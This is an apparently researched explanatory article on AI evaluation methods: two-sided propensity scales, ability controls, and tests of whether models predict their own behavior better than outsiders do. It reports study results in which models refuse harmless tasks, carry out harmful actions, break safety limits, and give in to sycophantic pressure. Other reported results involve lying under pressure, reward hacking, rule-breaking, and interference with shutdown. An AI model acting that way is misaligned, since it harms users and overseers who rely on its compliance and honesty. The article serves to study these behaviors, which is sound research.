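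Suppose the price question has limits of −1 and 2, and a is 1. Then r is 1.5, a′ is 1.95 and A is 1.11.

| Model's level θ | Rising curve | Falling curve | Chance of choosing 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 55% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 14% |

The models at −2 and 3 fail equally often for opposite reasons, so an evaluator can't tell them apart with one item. With many items whose intervals differ, they can find the θ that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the falling curve disappears and the formula becomes the ordinary logistic model.

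Each item needs two limits because a single ideal level doesn't show how far a model can depart from that level and still answer correctly. A preference for red or blue doesn't affect the answer to "What is 15 × 4?", so any level will do. But if a yellow pot holds $101 and a red and a blue pot hold $100 each, even a slight preference for red or blue leads to the wrong choice, so the level has to be close to zero. Both intervals are centered on zero, but the first is infinitely wide and the second is very narrow.

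### Moving models along four scales

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and *ultracrepidarianism* (giving opinions on things one doesn't know about). They wrote about 350 multiple-choice items for each propensity and kept them easy, so that skill would matter as little as possible. One item offers a red car that gets 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that gets 14.9 and a yellow one that gets 21.2. A model without a color preference should choose the yellow car. GPT-4.1 estimated each item's interval using a written rubric that describes levels from −3 to +3.

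Twelve models answered the items under eight conditions. Seven conditions used a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, to tell the model to act at a level from −3 to +3. The eighth had no such prompt. For most models and propensities, the correlation between the instructed and measured levels was at least 0.9. The exceptions included GPT-4o, at 0.60 for seeking company, and a Nemotron model, at 0.12.

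To test whether propensities improve predictions, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which of 360 reading questions a model would answer correctly. Half of these questions had no answer in the accompanying passage, so the correct response was to say so. The classifier received ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 abilities, with or without the question's propensity intervals. They measured its success by the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Adding the intervals raised this from about 0.67 to 0.69.

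On six existing benchmarks, including law school admission questions, the gain was 0.019 when the classifier predicted results on a benchmark it had not seen, and there was a gain for 10 of the 12 models. When it had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the average gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

So propensity ratings add a little to ability ratings, at least on unfamiliar benchmarks. But these results don't test whether a model's measured propensity predicts its behavior elsewhere, because the classifier's inputs described the questions, not the model's position on the four scales. The ultracrepidarianism intervals may also have helped on the reading questions just by marking which ones had no answer. A stronger test would estimate θ for each model on one set of items and use it to predict which models will overreach on another.

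### A battery of 28 propensities

In October 2026, some of the same researchers released a much larger set of materials in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026). It covers 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power, agreeableness, Machiavellianism and Schwartz's ten values. Experts wrote a rubric for each propensity, and GPT-4o used the rubrics to write 8,376 items, each with an intended interval. The item banks range from 48 items for conformity to 420 each for cooperativeness and 13 other propensities.

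GPT-5.1 then estimated the intervals from the rubrics without seeing the intended ones. Both limits matched exactly for 30.5% of items and were within one level for 83.2%. The share within one level was lower for universalism (54.4%) and benevolence (64.4%), two of the propensities that matter most to claims about values.

An error of one level greatly changes the predicted chance of success. In the price question, a model at level 2 has a 55% chance of success when the upper limit is 2, but a 7% chance when the limit is 1 and a 90% chance when it is 3. Errors in opposite directions may partly cancel over hundreds of items, but GPT-5.1 erred systematically, extending short intervals and shortening long ones.

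Agreement between the two models also can't show that the intervals are right, because both models worked from the same rubrics and probably share many habits, as other language models do. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth, and they have not yet used the battery to estimate any model's propensities. An evaluator could check the intervals by having many models answer the items, estimating the limits from their answers, and comparing those limits with the annotated ones.

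The battery also makes little use of the two-sided curve. Each item tests for bias in only one direction, so every intended interval extends to one end of the scale, such as from −2 to +3. If the evaluator enters +3 as the upper limit on an item that tests for recklessness, the formula gives an extremely cautious model only about a 50% chance of success, even though extreme caution shouldn't hurt performance on that item. Replacing the limit with infinity would fix this.

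Calibration is a harder problem. Romero and colleagues suggest using system prompts to shift a model along each scale, as in the earlier study. That study's prompt for strong risk aversion told the model to take the safer option unless the risky one offered a massive advantage, such as more than twice the expected value. This rule closely resembles the rubric used to set the intervals. A model that follows it should score differently, but that would show only that the scale can detect the rule, not that it can detect a leaning in a model given no such rule.

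Following the rule also takes skill. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues told a small Qwen model to strongly prefer risk (level −2), its measured level was +3.64, close to extreme caution. The score can't show whether the model misunderstood the prompt, miscalculated or resisted.

Many of the battery's items also state a goal, such as maximizing expected value, that fixes the correct option. A capable model that follows instructions will get nearly everything right and score close to zero on every scale, but it could still have strong leanings that appear only when the instructions leave the choice open. These items measure whether a bias is strong enough to override an explicit goal, which is a useful but narrower question.

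### Checking ability on the same task

The harmless versions that Zhou and colleagues used are the most direct control for ability, because they require the same clicks and forms as the harmful ones. *AgentHarm* (2024) also pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic, to measure skill separately from refusals.

Accounting for differences in ability can change a comparison between models considerably. UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate computers, carried out the harmful action in 45.8% of runs, against 82.2% for a larger one, OpenCUA. But UI-TARS finished only 60.0% of the harmless versions, while OpenCUA finished 98.7%. Dividing each harm rate by the completion rate gives about 76% and 83%, so most of the apparent difference in caution disappears. This correction is rough because it assumes that a model can finish the same share of harmful tasks as of harmless ones.

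A model may decline to complete a harmless task that it is able to complete. Claude Opus 5, with extended reasoning off, stopped before the final action in 32.5% of the harmless versions and failed to finish only 2.0%. Stopping that often is a disposition, and counting it as inability would hide it. Evaluators should therefore record refusals and failures separately. *SafeArena* (2025) does this for web tasks, and its refusal counts help explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed fewer harmful tasks than other models.

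### Scoring only what a model can do

With enough samples, the evaluator can score a model only on items whose harmless version it completes reliably, for instance in eight of ten attempts. When comparing two models, the evaluator should then use only items that meet this standard for both models, because otherwise the weaker model is scored on an easier set. The evaluator should also report how many items remain. For GPT-6.1-sol at high effort, as few as a quarter could remain, and those are probably the simplest tasks.

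*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to knowledge and aims to separate lying from ignorance. As *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes it, the evaluator first asks what the model believes, then pressures it to say something false and checks whether it contradicts that belief. A model that believes Lyon is the capital of France is wrong but not dishonest when it says so under pressure. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, which a test of accuracy alone would not have shown.

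### Matching models on ability

If item-by-item checks are impractical, the evaluator can compare models with similar skill. In *VirtualCrime* (2026), a simulation of criminal tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out individual steps almost equally well but differed widely in their propensity for harm. Skill at carrying out steps therefore probably doesn't explain the difference.

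Comparisons should match models on the skill that the task requires. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety scores and their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two replies. General quality therefore accounts for about 1% of the variation in safety scores, so matching on it would remove very little of that variation. Skill at the task could still matter, because two models with equal ratings can differ greatly in how well they operate a booking site.

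Comparing a model with itself under different conditions avoids most of this difficulty. At the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (*Propensity Inference*, 2026) did this with 23 models. They varied 12 features of simulated workplaces, such as whether the model's goals conflicted with those of the people around it, and measured how each change affected the odds that the model would do something people would disapprove of. A model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown may care little about being shut down, or may just be reluctant to interfere with anything. Comparing cases where interference would prevent the shutdown with cases where it wouldn't helps to distinguish these explanations.

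Even then, the model has to notice the change. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it made little difference whether an action would achieve its purpose, which suggests that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences. But the models may have missed this feature. The researchers note that their descriptions of it were often subtle, while conflicts and threats sometimes filled several paragraphs.

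### Noticing a harm and acting on it

Zhou and colleagues checked for this kind of failure by showing models the pages from each task and asking whether to proceed. With extended reasoning on, the models said to stop in 90% to 97% of harmful cases and 9% to 15% of harmless ones. They said to stop even in 81% to 89% of the cases where they had carried out the harmful action themselves. The models could evidently recognize the harm when shown the relevant pages.

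The models may still care about the harm. When interrupted just before the final click and asked whether to go ahead, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash said to stop in only 2% to 14% of the harmful cases where the crucial fact had appeared in an earlier email. It may have lost track of the fact by then.

Another control used ordinary limits instead of safety limits, such as a £250 cap on the price of a tour rather than a medical limit on altitude. With reasoning on, DeepSeek broke 92.6% of these limits, compared with 52.6% of the matching safety limits. The comparison is imperfect because the model seems to treat budgets as negotiable, and it broke 38.5% of them even when the user stated the limit directly. Still, much of the apparent indifference to safety could be a general weakness in using facts from earlier screens.

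## Testing whether a model predicts itself better than other models can

An evaluator could avoid a lot of testing if a model that leans toward profit reported this leaning. But the evaluator first needs to know whether the report draws on anything specific to that model. An accurate forecast of its own answers isn't enough to show this. In the invented test of 100 items, for example, any competent model could have forecast most of the answers.

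The usual solution is to compare a model's forecasts of its own behavior (*self-prediction*) with forecasts of that same behavior by a second model, the outsider (*cross-prediction*). If both have the same evidence about past behavior and the model still forecasts itself better, it may have *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that the outsider lacks.

### How the test works

Binder and colleagues recorded how a model answered thousands of prompts from six datasets. For example, a model might complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". They then turned each record into a question about a property of the answer, such as what the second character of the model's answer would be if it received this prompt. Here the right answer is "u". If they had asked for the whole answer, the model could have ignored the hypothetical and responded to the prompt.

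The model was trained on about 30,000 of these questions with the right answers, and the outsider was trained on an equal number about the same model. Both then predicted the model's behavior on six new datasets, without reasoning in writing first. The new datasets tested the same properties on different material. For example, after training on the second character of Wikipedia sentences, both had to predict the second character of an animal's name.

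Training a model to forecast itself also slightly changes how it behaves, so Binder and colleagues trained the outsider on the model's behavior after this change, which gave the outsider a small advantage. They also counted refusals to forecast as wrong answers, so that a model couldn't raise its score by forecasting only when it was confident.

The test also needs a baseline. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, a forecaster that always predicts "even" will be right 80% of the time without looking at any sequence. Binder and colleagues counted self-prediction as a success only if it beat this baseline of always giving the most common answer.

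Before training, the models did about as well as the baseline. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy in forecasting itself on the new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. The results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B were:

| Forecaster | Forecasting Llama 70B | Forecasting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o forecast itself better than Llama did, which could have been because GPT-4o is the more capable model. But Llama also beat GPT-4o at forecasting Llama, which greater capability can't explain. GPT-4o's accuracy in forecasting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 training examples, so more data didn't close the gap. The weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in forecasting itself.

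A model might also predict itself well because it has memorized a description of itself. To test this, the researchers took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training changed its behavior but included no questions about that behavior. On new prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. If the model had been relying on a memorized description, its predictions would have matched the old behavior more often.

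### Is the model only answering a rephrased question?

Readers of the paper suggested a simpler explanation. Suppose the question is "If you were asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, what would be the third letter of your response?" The trained model might read this as "What is the third letter of the next country?" It would then pick a country and find the letter without considering its own behavior. It would still predict its answer better than another model could, because it tends to pick the same country each time, while the other model tends to pick a different country from the one it would pick.

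The researchers replied that the model has to work out a property of an answer it never writes down, which takes more than rephrasing. They added that untrained models do badly on these questions, although rephrasing alone should be easy. The critics answered that training may teach a model to ignore the hypothetical, and one of the researchers agreed that the words "if you were asked" may not matter.

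The two sides largely agree on what the model may be doing. The paper itself suggests *self-simulation*, in which the model internally produces its answer and then computes the property. The two sides disagree about whether to call this introspection. Binder compared it to imagining yourself at the lever in the trolley problem. Noticing what you would do may teach you something about your values, even though you only answered the question in your head.

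In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that self-simulation involves privileged access, but they argue that introspection also requires the model to represent its own internal states. They point out that a model uses its internal states to judge whether a film review is positive, yet nobody concludes that it is examining those states. Accuracy alone can't show whether a model examines its internal states, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that researchers also need evidence about the mechanism.

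An evaluator who only wants accurate forecasts can ignore this dispute. It matters more to one who hopes the model can report things it couldn't find out by internally answering one short question, such as why it prefers subscription fees.

### Long answers and sycophancy

If models predict their own behavior by simulating it, they should do poorly when the answer is too long to produce internally. Consistent with this, Binder and colleagues found that most models couldn't beat a baseline of always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a character in their story, or the length of their response. This seriously limits the use of self-prediction for studying values, because models usually express values in long replies or series of actions.

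The self-prediction advantage also disappeared on a test of sycophancy. The researchers trained Llama 70B to predict whether it would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% baseline. But GPT-4o, trained on the same records, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time, so Llama had no better access to its own tendency to give in than GPT-4o did.

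One possible reason is that models tend to give in on the same questions, such as those where the first answer was uncertain. GPT-4o could then predict Llama well by learning when assistants generally give in. If so, the overall scores could hide any advantage Llama has in predicting itself on the few questions where it behaves unusually.

### How agreement dilutes an advantage

Suppose a model and an outsider would give the same answer on 80% of items. The outsider can predict the model's answers to those items by answering them itself, so the model's private information gives it little advantage. On the other 20%, suppose the model predicts itself correctly 70% of the time and the outsider predicts it correctly 30% of the time.

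| Items | Self-prediction | Cross-prediction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models give the same answer (80%) | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| Models give different answers (20%) | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| All items | 74% | 66% | 8 points |

The advantage is 40 points on the 20% of items where the models disagree, but only 0.2 × 40 = 8 points over all items. If the models disagreed on only 5% of items, the same 40-point advantage would add just 2 points overall, which an evaluator could easily miss.

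Reporting the two groups separately also makes the advantage easier to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 items and independent errors, the overall gap of 8 points is about four times its standard error. The 40-point gap on the 200 items where the models differ is almost nine times its standard error, because the 800 uninformative items no longer add noise.

The separate figures can also show an advantage that doesn't come from self-knowledge. An overall gap of 8 points could come from a 10-point advantage on items where the models agree and none where they differ. In that case, the model is probably just better at the mechanical part of the task, such as finding the second letter of a word.

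But looking only at items where the two models differ can be unfair to the outsider. An outsider that always forecasts its own choice will be wrong on all of these items, while random guessing between two options would be right on about half. A large gap might therefore reflect the outsider's poor strategy rather than the model's private information. The evaluator should compare both forecasters with a baseline that always predicts the most common answer on these items, and add a second outsider that wasn't used to select them. As with any selected items, the evaluator should also score the forecasts on fresh answers.

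### Why predicting correctness is a weak test

Some researchers ask models to forecast whether they will answer a factual question correctly. These forecasts help people decide when to trust an answer, but they are a poor test of privileged access, because questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for others.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether their own and each other's answers on the MMLU exam were correct. Given only the question, Llama predicted its own correctness with 69.35% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 69.0%. The two models were also about equally good at predicting Qwen's correctness.

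Llama answers about 66% of MMLU questions correctly, so a forecaster would score about 66% by always predicting that Llama will be correct. Neither model had learned to do much better than that baseline, so neither could show much of an advantage over the other.

When the forecasters also saw the answer, Qwen was better at judging both models. Qwen is more accurate on the exam, at 72%, so it can identify wrong answers more often. In this version, the test mainly measures knowledge of the subject. A strong outside model can therefore judge a model's answers better than the model itself can, even if the model has some information about its own confidence that the outsider lacks.

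Xiao and colleagues also trained a single forecaster on the records of eight models. On average, it was 2.22 percentage points more accurate than forecasters each trained on one model's records. It had more records to learn from, but the extra records could help only because the models' successes and failures have much in common. Including the model's name made no meaningful difference to the forecaster's accuracy.

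The outside predictor doesn't have to be a language model. In an earlier experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups by a model's internal activity and found that the model could learn from examples to classify new sentences. They took this as evidence of introspection. But when Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input alone, it did at least as well as the model. The groups reflected something in the sentences themselves, so the model didn't need to inspect its internal states. This check takes little compute, and an evaluator can run it before comparing any language models.

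### The similarity objection

Another problem, raised by a reader of Binder and colleagues' paper, is that a language model may predict itself well only because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. The reader compared this to splitting a dataset in half and fitting two kinds of statistical model to each half. The two models of the same kind may resemble each other more than they resemble the others, but nobody would call that self-knowledge.

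*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) describes a test designed to separate self-knowledge from similarity between models. It used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some pairs of models came from different families, while others differed only in the random seed used to start training, so they were nearly copies of each other.

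Song and colleagues measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. A pair might be "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The *actual preference* is the log probability the model assigns to the first sentence minus the log probability it assigns to the second. The *stated preference* comes from asking the model which sentence is better English and comparing the probabilities it gives to the two possible replies. They started with 1,048 pairs and analyzed the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, which reduces the dilution problem.

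If a model can report on itself, its stated preferences should correlate more strongly with its own actual preferences than with those of other models. But this would also be true if the correlation depended only on how similar two models are, because a model is most similar to itself. The researchers measured how strongly the actual preferences of each pair of models correlated, then used a regression to test whether self-reports matched a model's own preferences more closely than that similarity would predict.

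They found no such effect. Without the adjustment, a model's stated preferences correlated about 0.03 less with unrelated models' preferences than with its own, but closer relatives showed no significant difference. After the adjustment, its stated preferences correlated about 0.05 more with the preferences of unrelated models and more distant relatives than with its own. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word, gave similar results on news, Wikipedia, nonsense sentences and random sequences of words.

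This is good evidence that comparisons with unrelated models can mislead, but the regression could also miss accurate self-reports. Suppose a model's stated preferences are its own actual preferences plus random error. Then, for any other model B:

correlation of stated preferences with B's = correlation of stated preferences with the model's own × correlation of the model's actual preferences with B's

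If a model's stated preferences correlate at 0.8 with its actual preferences, and those correlate at 0.9 with a near-copy's actual preferences, its stated preferences will correlate at 0.72 with the near-copy's actual preferences. Similarity fully accounts for the drop from 0.8 to 0.72, so the regression would show no added effect for the model's own preferences, even though the model is reporting them accurately.

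The low correlations are therefore stronger evidence against self-knowledge here. No model's stated preferences correlated above 0.25 with its actual ones, so the reports contained little information about those preferences. But Song and colleagues hadn't trained the models to make such reports, and the untrained models in Binder and colleagues' study also did badly.

A better control for similarity is to use items on which the model and its closest relative behave differently, because knowing only what the two have in common can't help a forecaster tell them apart. Binder and colleagues' test of changed behavior comes close to this by comparing GPT-4o after the extra training with the earlier version on prompts where the two differ. The forecasts fit the later version better. But the researchers didn't train the earlier version to forecast the later one, so the test doesn't show whether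 a near-copy could have predicted the later version's behavior just as well.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets these results as showing that a model can predict itself because it has access to its learned concepts, even if it isn't aware of how it processes them. On this view, a near-copy with almost the same concepts should predict the model almost as well. The self-knowledge would then be specific to a family of models rather than to one member of it.

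### Judging one's own temperature

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter definition of introspection, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. The paper compares a model that reports its states accurately without this advantage to a person who wakes up and correctly reports a fever after reading the thermometer someone else used to take their temperature while they slept, since anyone else could have read it too.

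Their experiment concerned the other kind of temperature, a model's randomness setting. Earlier researchers had asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether the temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated this with two GPT and two Gemini models, but also asked for "factual" or "crazy" sentences. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting, so they were evidently judging the style of the text.

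The researchers then had every model judge the temperature used to generate sentences, both its own and those of the other models. A model judged its own temperature no better than another model did, and none of the methods beat guessing.

The study shows why the test needs another model for comparison. Without one, a model's explanation of its own temperature might sound like self-knowledge. But the study is weak evidence about self-knowledge in general. Temperature affects the random draw made after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model may have no internal trace of the setting to report. The comparison also can't show that one model has an advantage when all of them are guessing.

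### Later studies that disagree

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, and two large studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps others to predict its next. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then forecasts what the first will say about a similar patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age, both with and without the explanation. The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases on health, business and ethics. It measured

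normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision. The models' own explanations were more helpful in all five families. The difference was largest for GPT-5 models, at 4.3 points after rounding, with a normalized gain of 35.9% from their own explanations and 31.7% from the replacements. It was smallest for Gemma 3 models, at 1.7 points.

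These figures are points of normalized gain, not accuracy, and the effect is consistent but small. If a forecaster is right 70% of the time without an explanation, 4.3 points of normalized gain add about 1.3 percentage points of accuracy, and 1.7 points add about 0.5.

The advantage may also come from similarity. Requiring the same decision makes the comparison fairer, but two models can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, one because of the patient's age and the other because of the chest pain. The main comparison also excluded models from the same family, whose explanations are the most likely to work equally well. It therefore shows that a model's explanation fits its own decisions better than an unrelated model's does, but not that only the model itself could have written an explanation that fits this well.

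In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested forecasts about less artificial behavior. They collected unexpected behavior, mostly from responses to real users' prompts, and had an AI investigator edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

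The researchers turned these experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 questions about themselves and, separately, on an equal number about each other. On more than 1,300 new questions about each model, the other model did as well as the model itself. Claude Opus 4.8, without this training, did about as well or slightly better just by reading the conversation. Much of the information needed to predict the behavior was therefore in the conversation itself.

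This seems to conflict with a result in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which used nearly the same two models. The researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to exam questions and trained both models to predict whether and how Qwen's answer would change without the hint. Qwen got the whole prediction right 83.4% of the time, and Llama 58.1%.

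Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may need more training to appear on varied tasks. Answer length may also matter. In the hint test, Qwen mainly needs to predict which letter it would choose without the hint, and it can compute that internally. It can't compute a long reply to a real user in the same way. But answer length can't be the whole explanation, because Binder and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama 70B had no advantage in predicting the effect of hints.

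Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much the choice of comparison model matters. They trained several models to describe which kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2, the unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the earlier Llama 3 8B scored 77.0. If Qwen had been the only comparison, the result would have suggested that Llama 3.1 has information about itself that other models lack.

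| Study | What the model forecast or explained | Model against outsider | Control for similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of its short answers | 48.5% against 31.8% for Llama 70B | None in this comparison |
| Song and colleagues on language | Its preferences between sentences or words | No advantage | Near-copies and a regression |
| Xiao and colleagues | Whether its answer is correct | 69.35% against 69.0% | None in this comparison |
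| Mayne and colleagues | Reasons for its decisions | 1.7 to 4.3 points more normalized gain | Same decision only |
| Li and colleagues on hints | Effect of removing a hint | 83.4% against 58.1% | None in this comparison |
| Li and colleagues on features | What activates its internal features | 76.2 against 77.0 for a relative and 70.3 for an unrelated model | Close relatives |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Effect of editing a prompt | No advantage | None |

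In this table, models have a clear advantage only over unrelated outsiders. That is a reason to doubt the positive results, since similarity could account for some or all of the gap. Karvonen and colleagues' result doesn't have this problem, because the model failed to win even though using an unrelated outsider should have made it easier. Blandfort and Pawar, who had models forecast rates of behavior across many situations, also found that a model's own record was no more useful to it than another model's.

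### When no advantage appears

A study may find no advantage even if one exists. With about 1,400 questions and two forecasters that are each right 75% of the time, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy extends about 3 percentage points either way if their errors are independent. A study of this size could easily miss the advantage of about one point that Mayne and colleagues' results might imply.

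*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) recommends reporting an *equivalence bound*, the largest effect still plausible given the data, instead of only saying that a difference wasn't significant. For example, if the model beats the outsider by 0.5 points and the interval extends 3 points either way, the evaluator can report that any advantage is probably below 3.5 points.

Even that bound may allow a large advantage on some questions. If the two models behave differently on only 10% of the questions, an overall advantage of 3.5 points could mean an advantage of 35 points on those questions. To rule this out, the evaluator has to calculate the bound separately for the questions on which the models differ, and include enough of them to make the bound narrow. If one of the outsiders is closely related to the model, the same questions also provide the control for similarity.

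## Testing whether a self-description fits one model or all of them

If a model says it sometimes gives in when users push back, it is probably right, because most assistants do. Research on how well people judge one another has the same problem. In 1955, Lee Cronbach pointed out that a description of a person can be accurate simply because it fits the typical person. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* gives the example of Paige, who forms an accurate impression of Tyler. She may have noticed something about Tyler, or she may just know what people are usually like.

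Cronbach considered a judge who rates several people on several traits, and split the judge's accuracy into four components. If we replace people with models and traits with items, these components correspond to the parts of the crossed equation.

| Component | What an accurate judge knows | Part of the crossed equation |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | How high the ratings are overall | Grand mean |
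| Differential elevation | Which models score higher overall | Model-wide offset |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which items score higher for most models | Item effect |
| Differential accuracy | Where each model departs from that pattern | Item-specific difference |

According to the psychologist David Kenny, most analysts count differential elevation and differential accuracy as real accuracy, though the other two components can also be meaningful. A forecaster who knows which situations lead most assistants to misbehave has useful knowledge, but it isn't knowledge of a particular model.

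A description can be accurate mostly because it fits the average person, which psychologists used to call stereotype accuracy and now call normative accuracy. In *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions*, people's ratings of someone they had just encountered followed the average person's profile with a coefficient of 0.64, and followed what set that individual apart with a coefficient of 0.12.

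A model's self-description can correlate with its behavior even when it only describes the average assistant. Suppose assistants on average abandon a correct answer in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of cases in four exam subjects, while one model does so in 20%, 10%, 40% and 30%. If this model gives the average figures as its own, they correlate with its behavior at 0.6. Yet they are off by 10 points in every subject and don't show how the model differs from other assistants.

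### Measuring the behavior and setting conditions aside

Blandfort and Pawar designed their study to separate these kinds of accuracy. For each of nine evaluations, they measured a model's rate of some behavior in every condition, collected forecasts of those rates, and calculated the correlation between the forecasts and the measured rates. A high correlation means the forecaster can tell in which conditions the behavior is more common.

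Blandfort and Pawar tested six small or medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each of those three with reasoning on and off and counted each setting as a separate model, for a total of twelve. When they averaged the behavior of the other models, they left out the other setting of the model under test because it would have been a near-copy.

They also set aside part of each evaluation as a test split. For example, the capability evaluation measures accuracy in 57 exam subjects, and they used 34 to develop their methods and 23 for the test. They chose prompts using the development split, wrote down 13 predictions, and then scored the test split once. Nine predictions were correct, one was partly correct and three were wrong.

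In the development part, models' forecasts seemed to fit their own behavior better than other models' behavior, by 0.21 on PropensityBench and 0.17 on the capability evaluation. This could easily have been published as a discovery, but it did not replicate in the test part, where the differences were −0.11 and +0.03.

### Calculating the model-specific share

Even a perfect forecast wouldn't correlate perfectly with the measured rates, because each rate comes from a limited number of answers. The *noise ceiling*, c, is the highest correlation a perfect forecast could reach. Suppose a model's true accuracy averages 50% over many subjects, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Measuring its accuracy with 20 questions per subject adds a random error of about 10 points. True differences between subjects then make up 0.21² / (0.21² + 0.10²), or about 0.82, of the variance in the measured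 rates. The ceiling is the square root of that, about 0.9.

Blandfort and Pawar estimated the ceiling by simulating repeat measurements for each model and evaluation. They excluded cases where random error made up more than half the variance, which corresponds to a ceiling below about 0.71.

Now let r be the correlation between a model's measured rates and the cross-model mean, which is the average rate of the other models in each condition. Random error in the model's rates weakens this correlation by the factor c, so the correlation with its true rates would be r / c. The square of r / c is the share of the true variation that the cross-model mean accounts for. What remains is the *model-specific share*:

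model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

If c is 0.9 and r is 0.88, the share is 1 − 0.956, or about 0.04, so other models' behavior explains nearly everything. If c is still 0.9 but r is 0.6, the share is about 0.56.

In the test part, the share was about 0.04 on the capability evaluation and 0.10 on an evaluation of *reward hacking*, where a model can earn extra points by choosing an answer it believes is wrong. It was 0.62 on PropensityBench and 0.76 on DiscrimEval, which measures whether an applicant's demographics change a model's decisions about loans or jobs. Two evaluations use τ²-bench, in which the model works for an airline and a customer demands something the rules forbid. The share was 0.69 on the one that measures how often the model transfers the customer to a human, and about 0.97 on the one that measures how often it breaks the rules.

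These figures are upper bounds on what a model could know about itself. A model may have a stable habit of giving in on geography questions because of an accident of training, and have no way of detecting it. The cross-model mean also comes from only a handful of models, so it captures shared behavior imperfectly, and the formula counts any shared behavior the mean misses as specific to the model. Adding close relatives of the model to the pool would lower the model-specific share, because related models tend to have the same habits.

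The highest figure is especially rough because the rule-breaking test has only seven conditions, and two unrelated sets of seven numbers can easily have a correlation anywhere between −0.75 and +0.75. For the rule-breaking test, the cross-model mean correlated with models' behavior at −0.09 in the test part but +0.32 in the development part.

The model-specific share also leaves out a model's overall level of sycophancy. If a model gives in 20 percentage points more often than the average assistant in every subject, it is far more sycophantic than the others, but its rates correlate perfectly with the cross-model mean, so its model-specific share is zero. In Cronbach's terms, the correlations in this study can reveal stereotype accuracy and differential accuracy, but not differential elevation.

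### Whose behavior do the forecasts fit?

Models read only a description of a situation and forecast how often they would act in a certain way. Their forecasts correlated with their behavior at +0.04. Some answered 0% for every condition, which Blandfort and Pawar scored as a correlation of zero. When the models saw the exact questions from the evaluation, the correlation rose to +0.24.

That result may not reflect even modest self-knowledge. When the researchers showed the models the same questions and asked what capable AI agents in general would do, the forecasts correlated with each model's behavior at +0.28. The 95% confidence interval for the advantage of self-forecasts over these general ones runs from −0.10 to +0.03, so any advantage is probably below 0.03. The average of the other models' forecasts about themselves correlated more strongly with a model's behavior, at +0.35.

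| Evaluation | Behavior | Forecast about itself | Forecast about AI agents in general | Other models' forecasts about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.62 |
| Reward hacking | Choosing a wrong answer for extra points | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
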